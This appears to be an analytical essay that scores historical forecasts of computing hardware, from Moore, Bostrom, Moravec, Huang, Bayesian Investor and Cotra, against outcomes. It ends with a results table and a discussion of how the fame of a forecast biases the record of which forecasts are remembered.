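Moravec expected in 1998 that a machine with the computing power of a human brain, which he put at 10¹⁴ instructions per second, would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. That sum is about $2,000 in 2025 money. In Epoch AI's data, the average dollar spent on AI chips in late 2025 bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second (speed times number of bits). So $2,000 bought

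2,000 × 1.4 × 10¹² / 16 = 1.75 × 10¹⁴

operations per second at 16 bits, or about 9 × 10¹³ at 32 bits. On this measure, Moravec's forecast came true in the middle of the decade he named, 27 years after he made it.

Moravec's forecast would have failed badly for the kind of computer he was writing about. Bostrom put a high-end PC of 2000 at about 10⁹ instructions per second. By Coyle and Hampton's figures, CPU performance has risen roughly a hundredfold since then, which gives 10¹¹, or a thousandth of Moravec's target. The forecast succeeds only if we use GPUs and accept low-precision arithmetic. We must also count only the price of the chip, and Nvidia doesn't sell a $2,000 share of a data-centre GPU. Consumers can buy cheaper graphics cards, but those are different products.

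### Clock speeds and announced endings

Markov recalled an industry consensus that 45-nanometre processors would run at 10 billion cycles a second, which was 1.3 to 1.7 doublings too high. Extending the growth in clock speed up to 2004 gives 8 billion cycles a second in 2007 and almost 11 billion in 2008, the years when Intel was introducing its 45-nanometre processors. The experts' forecast was therefore about the same as a simple extrapolation, even though they knew about leakage and heat.

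Most forecasters who announced an end to progress named too early a date. Moore told lithography engineers in 1995, "I have no idea what will happen beyond 0.18 microns", and saw no way for conventional optics to go further. Chip makers later used 193-nanometre light to print features of 0.038 microns, which fit about 22 times as many features into the same area. Moore half expected to be wrong, and admitted that he and others had said the same about one micron.

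Bayesian Investor's *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) predicted that growth in chip density would stop around 2021 or 2022, when chips reached Landauer's bound. The date was wrong, since density was still rising in 2026. The reason was also wrong, since logic gates are far above that bound by Ho and colleagues' estimate.

Bostrom's claim that "present silicon technology" would reach its physical limit in about 2007 is impossible to score because the phrase is ambiguous. His date was only a few years too late if he meant shrinking transistors while lowering their voltage, but he was wrong if he meant silicon chips in general, which manufacturers were still improving in 2026.

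One of Moore's warnings held up. In 1995 he extended the trend in chip sales and found that they would reach 1 percent of world output by about 2005 and 10 percent by about 2025. He thought this impossible and predicted that sales growth would have to slow. Even with the AI boom, chip sales are still far below 10 percent of world output. Extending the trend failed here because sales can't keep growing as a share of world output, a limit that simple arithmetic could reveal. The limits on optics depended on what engineers could invent, which is much harder to predict.

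### Forecasts for AI chips

Epoch AI quotes Jensen Huang as claiming a "25x improvement every 5 years" in GPU performance. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. The B300 of 2025 is about seven times as fast at 16 bits, and about 45 times as fast if it uses 4-bit numbers while the A100 stays at 16. Huang's figure lies between the two, so whether it came true depends on the format. Computing per dollar, which his claim did not cover, rose only about fourfold over the same five years.

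Bayesian Investor forecast in late 2017 that the cost of AI computing would keep falling about tenfold per decade until after 2030. That implies a 6-fold gain in computing per dollar over the first eight years. At the rates Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the gain was about 16-fold for 16-bit computing and 9-fold for 32-bit, so the forecast was too low by 1.3 doublings and half a doubling, respectively. The post had considered estimates of 4 to 12 years for each tenfold fall and judged the slower end more realistic.

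The reasoning behind that forecast was much less accurate than the forecast itself. It used Wright's law, with a median assumption that shipments of AI hardware would grow about 15 percent a year. Spending on AI chips grew 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI, whereas 15 percent annual growth would have multiplied it by 1.5. The price forecast was still accurate to within about a factor of two despite this error about demand, which is further evidence that lower production costs don't quickly reduce AI chip prices.

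The researcher Ajeya Cotra used a hardware trend for the same purpose as Bostrom in 2020, when she drafted a report on when AI might become transformative. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, she assumed that computing per dollar would double about every 2.5 years around 2025. She chose a rate between the one- to two-year doubling of Moore's law and the three to four years she gave for the decade up to 2018.

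Epoch AI's 2022 estimate of 2.46 years for GPUs is very close to her figure, but it only weakly confirms her forecast, because most of the chips in the data were on sale before she wrote. Later chips give a better test. By Epoch AI's estimates, a dollar bought 3.7 times as much computing with a GB300 in late 2025 as with an A100 in early 2023. The A100 was already an old design by then, and adjusting its price for inflation since 2020 raises the gain to about 4.3 times. Her assumption implies a fourfold gain in five years, while the naive trend of the previous decade implies a gain of between 2.4 and 3.2 times.

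Cotra's forecast does worse on other measures. Epoch AI's sales-weighted average doubled every 1.7 years, with an interval that excludes her 2.5 years. But that series covers only one change of chip generation, so the comparison over five years deserves more weight. Cotra was also forecasting the total computation a dollar buys, which for many users depends on rents. At her rate, a petaFLOP-hour that cost $1.72 on an H100 contract in October 2025 should have cost about $1.27 in November 2026. The estimates for Blackwell chips at that date ranged from $1.74 to $2.23. Her assumption would look too optimistic if it were scored on rents in late 2026, but it concerns the long run, and one year of shortage doesn't refute it.

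### Results

| Forecast | Horizon | Predicted | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965: components per chip in 1975 | 10 years | 65,000 | 32,000 | 1 doubling too high |
| Moore, 1975: the same, extended to 1995 | 20 years | 190 million | At least 67 million | Up to 1.5 doublings too high |
| Moore, 1995: finest lines from conventional optics | Open | About 0.18 microns | 0.038 microns | Wrong |
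| Bostrom, 1997: 10¹⁴ operations per second | 7–11 years | 2004–2008 | 2005, also at a fixed budget | In range |
| Bostrom, 1997: 10¹⁷ operations per second | 18–27 years | 2015–2024 | 2018, or about 2019 at a fixed budget | In range |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | 22–31 years | 2020s | About 2025 on AI chips | In range, but not for CPUs |
| Bostrom, 2000: speed of Blue Gene | 5 years | 10¹⁵ by about 2005 | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 1.8 doublings too high |
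| Industry consensus: clock speed at 45 nanometres | Unclear | 10 billion cycles a second | 3–4 billion | 1.3–1.7 doublings too high |
| Huang: GPU speed | 5 years | 25 times | 7 times at 16 bits, 45 times with 4-bit numbers | Depends on format |
| Bayesian Investor, 2017: end of density growth | 4–5 years | 2021 or 2022 | Still growing in 2026 | Wrong |
| Bayesian Investor, 2017: computing per dollar | 8 years so far | 6 times | 9–16 times | 0.5–1.3 doublings too low |
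| Cotra, 2020: computing per dollar | 5 years so far | 4 times | 3.7–4.3 times | Accurate for purchases |

Forecasts of broad measures, such as computing per dollar or the speed of the fastest machine, were more accurate than forecasts about one design. When clock speeds stopped rising, engineers could add more cores, and when Blue Gene disappointed, they could build later machines around GPUs. These substitutes made up for the shortfalls in the broad measures, but they did not make forecasts of clock speed itself any more accurate.

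Longer forecasts weren't clearly less accurate. The five-year forecast for Blue Gene missed by more than Moore's ten-year forecast did, and for some of the longest forecasts the outcome fell within the predicted range. But the long forecasts had the widest ranges, and a ten-year window for Moravec's machine allows more than six doublings at the rate he needed. The table supports point forecasts over five to ten years, with an error of one or two doublings. For longer periods, it supports a range of dates about a decade wide.

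Forecasters who relied on the latest growth rate tended to be too optimistic after fast growth and too pessimistic after slow growth. Bostrom's twelve-month doubling time came from the boom of the 1990s and was too short, while Bayesian Investor favoured the slow rates of the years before 2017 and was too pessimistic. Cotra did best by choosing a rate between the old trend and the recent one. Three cases are weak evidence, but one would expect this pattern because unusually fast or slow growth rarely lasts.

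### How fame biases the sample

These forecasts are on record mostly because people found them interesting, which favors accurate ones. Suppose forecasters' errors after ten years are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of two doublings. About 38 percent of the forecasts will be within one doubling of the truth. If people remember half of those and a tenth of the rest, 76 percent of the remembered forecasts will be that close, and a reader who judged the method by them would think it twice as reliable as it is.

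The revisions that Mollick describes also make the forecasting record look better than it is. A scorer who treats "Moore's law" as one forecast made in 1965 gives Moore credit for corrections that he and others made later. At its original rate of one doubling of components per year, the forecast would have been wrong by about nine doublings by 1995.

The successes aren't independent either, so counting them as separate confirmations would exaggerate the evidence. Bostrom relied on Moravec's work, and both men's long-range forecasts depended on computing getting cheaper for another twenty years, which it did. If it had stopped getting cheaper in 2005, both forecasts would have failed.

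Pessimists may have been more accurate than their best-known forecasts suggest. Writers like to quote failed predictions that Moore's law was about to end, because the failures make the law look unstoppable. Few people quote the engineers who correctly expected trouble with heat, and those engineers' warnings rarely included a date that anyone could check.

Hindcasting avoids this bias because the tester makes every forecast by the same rule and counts them all. But it can't test human judgement. To do that, a researcher would have to choose a source in advance, such as all the articles on chips in one trade magazine between 1975 and 1985, and score every dated forecast in it, including the forgotten ones.
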